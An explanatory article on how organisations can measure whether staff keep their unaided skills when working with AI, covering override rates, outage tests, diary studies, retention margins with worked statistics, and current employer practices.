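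The number of times people override the AI means little by itself. Suppose the AI makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases and staff correct half of them, or 150. If an update cuts the errors to 100 and staff still correct half, correct overrides fall to 50, although staff are as alert as before. The record should therefore show how often people who correctly disagreed with the AI kept their own answer, a measure called relative self-reliance. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends reviewing patterns of reliance as systems evolve or come into wider use, so an update is a good time for an extra check. The sample should include managers. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to do so.

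To track whether the team keeps its knowledge when staff leave, the operations manager can count how many people have recently shown that they can do each protected task unaided. If only one person can, the team would lose the ability if that person left. Within a month of someone leaving, a colleague can try one of that person's typical cases using the notes they left, to check that someone else can apply them, however complete they look.

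Trainees' results need to be recorded separately. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that current measurement captures the use of existing skill far more readily than the formation of new skill. If 15 experienced people score 85% unaided and five recruits score 60%, the team's average is nearly 79%. That looks healthy, but the average will fall when the experienced people retire if the recruits haven't improved.

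### What happens when the AI goes away

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers an unplanned test of how well programmers work without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but programmers were less able to close issues, which are entries describing faults and requests. Some people probably got round the ban with software that hides their location, so its true effect may be larger than these estimates.

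*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) looked at users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those affiliated with an organisation were about as active as before but became less likely to release software. The drop in releases appeared in the first two business days. An outage record should therefore count finished work as well as activity, and report the first days separately.

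A diary can record how people coped, which counts like these don't show. In the 2026 diary study by Oh and colleagues, ten people gave up chatbots for four working days and wrote 200 entries about the moments when they wanted one. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Many were reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden, but some who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, and four became clearer about which skills were central to their profession.

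A diary should accompany an AI-off test because it can't separate a badly arranged workflow from a lost ability. Oh and colleagues argue that the gaps in people's work are signs that they are adapting to a new technology, and should not count as individual shortcomings or lost skill. Adaptation is a fair explanation, since a workflow built around instant answers will stall without them whoever is doing the work. But ruling out lost skill goes too far, because all ten participants said that using chatbots had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

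The researchers chose people who scored high on a dependence scale, so the study is a poor guide to how a typical team would cope. But its questions are easy to reuse. During a planned exercise, staff can note what they wanted to ask the AI, how hard the task was, how they solved it instead and what they couldn't finish. They can add how long they expected each task to take and how long it took.

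### The framework by Riva and colleagues

*When AI performs, what remains?*, the October 2026 review by Giuseppe Riva and colleagues, separates three things an organisation might assess. Individual capability covers what a person can do unaided, remember later, apply to new problems and recognise as wrong. Organisational capability covers whether knowledge passes between teams and survives when staff leave, and whether people still produce a variety of solutions. The capability of people and AI together includes their joint output, how reliable it is, how well people oversee it and what it depends on.

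This separation lets an organisation record a gain in one capability alongside a loss in another. However, the four groups of measures above would not show if a department's reports improved but became more alike. Variety is worth tracking in work such as strategy or design, but there is little point in tracking it when 20 analysts are checking whether a contract contains a certain clause.

The review also sets out seven propositions that future studies could prove wrong.

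| Proposition | What to compare |
|---|---|
| P1: Learning suffers when AI supplies solutions in place of the steps that teach a skill | The same work with those steps left to the person |
| P2a: People learn more from hints, explanations, fading help or a first attempt of their own | AI that supplies solutions |
| P2b: With that kind of help, people learn no less than without AI, within a margin set beforehand | No AI |
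| P3: Asking for a judgment first only from people below a set level of skill catches errors at less cost | Asking everyone, or no one |
| P4a: Building the best performers' methods into a shared AI raises average quality | Teams without the shared AI |
| P4b: Shared models and prompts make teams' solutions more alike | Teams that first work out ideas independently |
| P4c: Teams whose AI replaces practice or documentation lose more in outages | Teams that keep up both |

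For an employer with several similar teams, P4c is the easiest to test. The employer could randomly choose half the teams to keep their written procedures up to date and practise using them, then put all the teams through the same planned outage.

Riva and colleagues propose five measures for organisations:

- choose task by task how people and AI should work together
- have people try first where they are still building competence
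- decide by policy how much the AI should slow people down or challenge them in high-stakes conversations
- ask in reviews which alternatives people discarded and how they changed the AI's proposals
- measure unassisted competence alongside assisted output, together with organisational signs such as recovery during outages

The review presents these as proposals to validate, "not as established practice". That caution is appropriate because the evidence mostly concerns individuals over minutes to weeks, and the claims about organisations are inferences from it. The learning experiments give some support to trying a task before using AI, but nobody has shown that tracking variety or staff turnover protects a firm's judgment. The review deliberately looked for findings that contradict the fear of lost skill, but its search was not systematic. A consultancy engagement with Ernst & Young helped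 fund the review.

### Setting a retention margin and reading a result

P2b uses the same reasoning as a retention margin, the fall in unassisted performance that an organisation will tolerate. The organisation can work out the margin from the harm a fall would do. Suppose its analysts handle 2,000 cases a year without the AI. Each percentage point of lost accuracy then means 20 more errors a year. If the organisation could tolerate 100 more, the margin is five points.

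Whoever sets the margin for an acceptable drop in unaided accuracy should also check how much of the benefit of practice it would let staff lose. If practised staff are right 80% of the time without the AI and unpractised staff 65%, a 15-point margin would let staff lose the whole benefit, and a 5-point margin would let them lose a third of it. The ability to spot the AI's errors needs its own margin, because staff can lose that ability while their accuracy without the AI stays the same.

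Suppose each of the 20 analysts takes 30 test cases before the AI arrives and 30 new ones a year later, which makes 600 per round. They get 480 right in the first round (80%) and 456 in the second (76%). The 95% interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates and *n* is the number of cases per round. With these figures, the change is −4 points, give or take 4.7, so the interval runs from about −8.7 to +0.7.

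The fall isn't statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval extends down to −8.7, so the team can't tell whether it kept the skill to within five points or lost more than that. A manager can't conclude from this result that the AI has done no harm to people's skills.

| 95% interval for the change | Reading with a margin of five points |
|---|---|
| −4 to +3 | The team kept the skill within the margin |
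| −4.5 to −0.5 | The skill fell, but by a tolerable amount |
| −8.7 to +0.7 | The test settles nothing |
| −9 to −1 | The skill fell, possibly by too much |
| −12 to −6 | The skill fell by too much |

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Its big advantage here is that a team can't pass by testing too little. A tiny test would usually find no significant fall, but its interval would be too wide for the team to pass.

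The drawback is that a team whose accuracy hadn't changed would still fail about 42% of the time with 600 cases per round. It would need about 1,000 cases per round for an 80% chance of passing, or about 2,900 if its true accuracy had slipped by two points, which the margin allows.

The calculation treats all 600 cases as independent, although some analysts may have changed more than others. A better method is to calculate each analyst's change and measure how much the 20 changes vary. If their standard deviation were 14 points, the interval would widen to between −10.6 and +2.6.

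A team should compare each later round with the first one. If it compares each year only with the year before, it could lose three points every year, stay within its margin each time, and be 15 points worse after five years.

### What to do about a poor result

If the result is unclear, the analysts should retest. Suppose they take another 600 new cases and get 77% right. The two later rounds together average 76.5%, and the interval for the change is −7.5 to +0.5 points, which is still unclear. Because the first round had only 600 cases, the change would remain uncertain by about 3.2 points either way however many new cases they tested, so they would have to score above 78.2% to pass. An organisation should therefore test the most cases in its baseline round. It should also fix the number of retests beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until it passes will eventually pass.

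If a team's unassisted score has fallen but its members still hold on to correct answers when the AI disagrees, the next step is more practice, preferably with feedback on what they missed. Practice takes little enough effort that a team might start before the retest. The retest will then measure how well people do after practice, so it can no longer confirm the original fall, but most employers care more about the skill their staff have now.

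If people do well alone but abandon correct answers when the AI contradicts them, the organisation should probably change how the AI presents its advice rather than add more solo practice. For example, it could collect the person's answer first or show evidence for each option. It can then check whether the share of correct disagreements rises and whether people also start rejecting good advice.

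Limiting the AI's use is more drastic, and it often adds more errors than it prevents. Suppose the analysts are right 90% of the time with the AI and 76% without it. Withholding it from 1,000 cases a year adds about 140 errors. A four-point loss of skill adds only 80 errors a year on the 2,000 cases they already handle alone, so the limit would do more harm than the loss even if it restored the skill completely. Limiting use makes more sense if the AI checks those 1,000 cases afterwards, or if the organisation chooses cases where errors are easy to correct.

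The last option is to accept losing the ability and be open about it. One participant in the diary study did this when she decided that, as a researcher, she didn't need to put effort into learning to code. An organisation should write down which ability it is giving up, who decided and when it will review the decision. It also needs another fallback, such as a few people who stay in practice, a contract with an outside firm or a rule that the work waits. It has to stop telling clients or regulators that its staff would catch errors they can no longer recognise.

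If an error could badly hurt somebody, the organisation should skip steps and have a second person check the unaided cases from the day of the poor result, then retest.

### What employers do now

Few employers seem to have a plan of this kind. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, surveyed 70 senior executives for Boston Consulting Group. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

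News reports have made these figures sound firmer than they are. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that half of "more than 70" leaders say critical skills are "actively eroding". The original survey asked 70 executives what they believed they were seeing and did not test any employees. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true share of leaders who hold this view could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%, and one in ten means about seven companies. BCG also sells advice on such problems. General Assembly, which sells training, surveyed 510 human-resources and training leaders, and 52% said AI was degrading skills such as communication and collaboration (Lagonsin, *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills*, 2026). These surveys are good evidence that leaders are concerned, but they are weak evidence that workers have lost skills.

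BCG's examples are more useful than its percentages. An Indian bank holds a structured session without AI on the first Friday of each month, with case discussions and design assignments. Shell has junior staff frame a problem and produce a baseline analysis before they use AI. Other companies run failure drills, in which they set up the AI to give false or unexpected answers and see how trainees respond. Goel and colleagues report early improvements at Shell, such as clearer reasons for decisions, but give no figures.

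Лубнина (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, reports that the software company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect staff from "cognitive atrophy". These are further from the job itself, and there is little reason to expect a puzzle to help someone spot a flawed contract. Martin, one of BCG's researchers, suggests that people work without AI for a week every quarter to prove they can still do the job. That would be demanding, but it would prove very little without a baseline or scored cases.

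Some employers track AI use instead of independence. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some require staff to use a set number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Employees short of their quota have a reason to give AI work they could have done themselves.

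### Surveillance, teaching to the test and blame

A log that shows whether people rely on the AI too much also shows who asked it basic questions. If managers can read the log, staff may ask such questions elsewhere, where the log won't capture them. Riva and colleagues recommend using results to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals. For example, each person could see their own score in private, while managers see only the team's.

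Chance variation is another reason for this. With 30 cases per round, about four of the 20 analysts would seem to lose ten points or more even if nobody's ability had changed, so a manager who called them in would be acting on noise. Where safety requires proof that a particular person is competent, the organisation needs a separate, longer assessment, with rules that staff know beforehand and a right to retake it.

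BCG, by contrast, advises employers to include human skills in performance reviews. Managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, assess how well employees challenge AI output, which Goel and colleagues say has reinforced accountability. But leaders at the software company Salesforce found that introducing new evaluation frameworks alongside new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance, so they kept the review schedule stable and changed the incentives. An employer that does rate how well employees challenge AI should count only justified objections, so that nobody gains by rejecting good AI advice.

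When a test affects people's careers, they are tempted to prepare for it at the expense of the work. A team can practise on last year's cases until it scores 90% without getting better at real cases. If people do much better on the test than in ordinary work without the AI, that suggests they have learned the test, even if each round uses new cases.

Blame is the hardest of these problems to prevent, because the decision has a person's name on it and not the designer's. In a survey of 8,800 employees by IBM (2026), which sells AI systems, 43% said the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI. Employees were more likely to feel safe questioning or overriding the AI where human-resources chiefs at least shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with people (76%) than where those chiefs only advised (43%). But well-run companies may both give these chiefs responsibility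 and make employees feel safe, so changing who is responsible might not make anyone feel safer.

The pattern of errors helps to separate design faults from individual ones. If 15 of 20 analysts accept the same wrong recommendation, the likely cause is the way the agent presented it. If only one does, that person may need help, or may have had twice as many cases that day. An incident report should therefore begin with what the agent displayed, how long the person had to decide and how many cases they had already handled. Readers should settle these points before they discuss anyone's skill.
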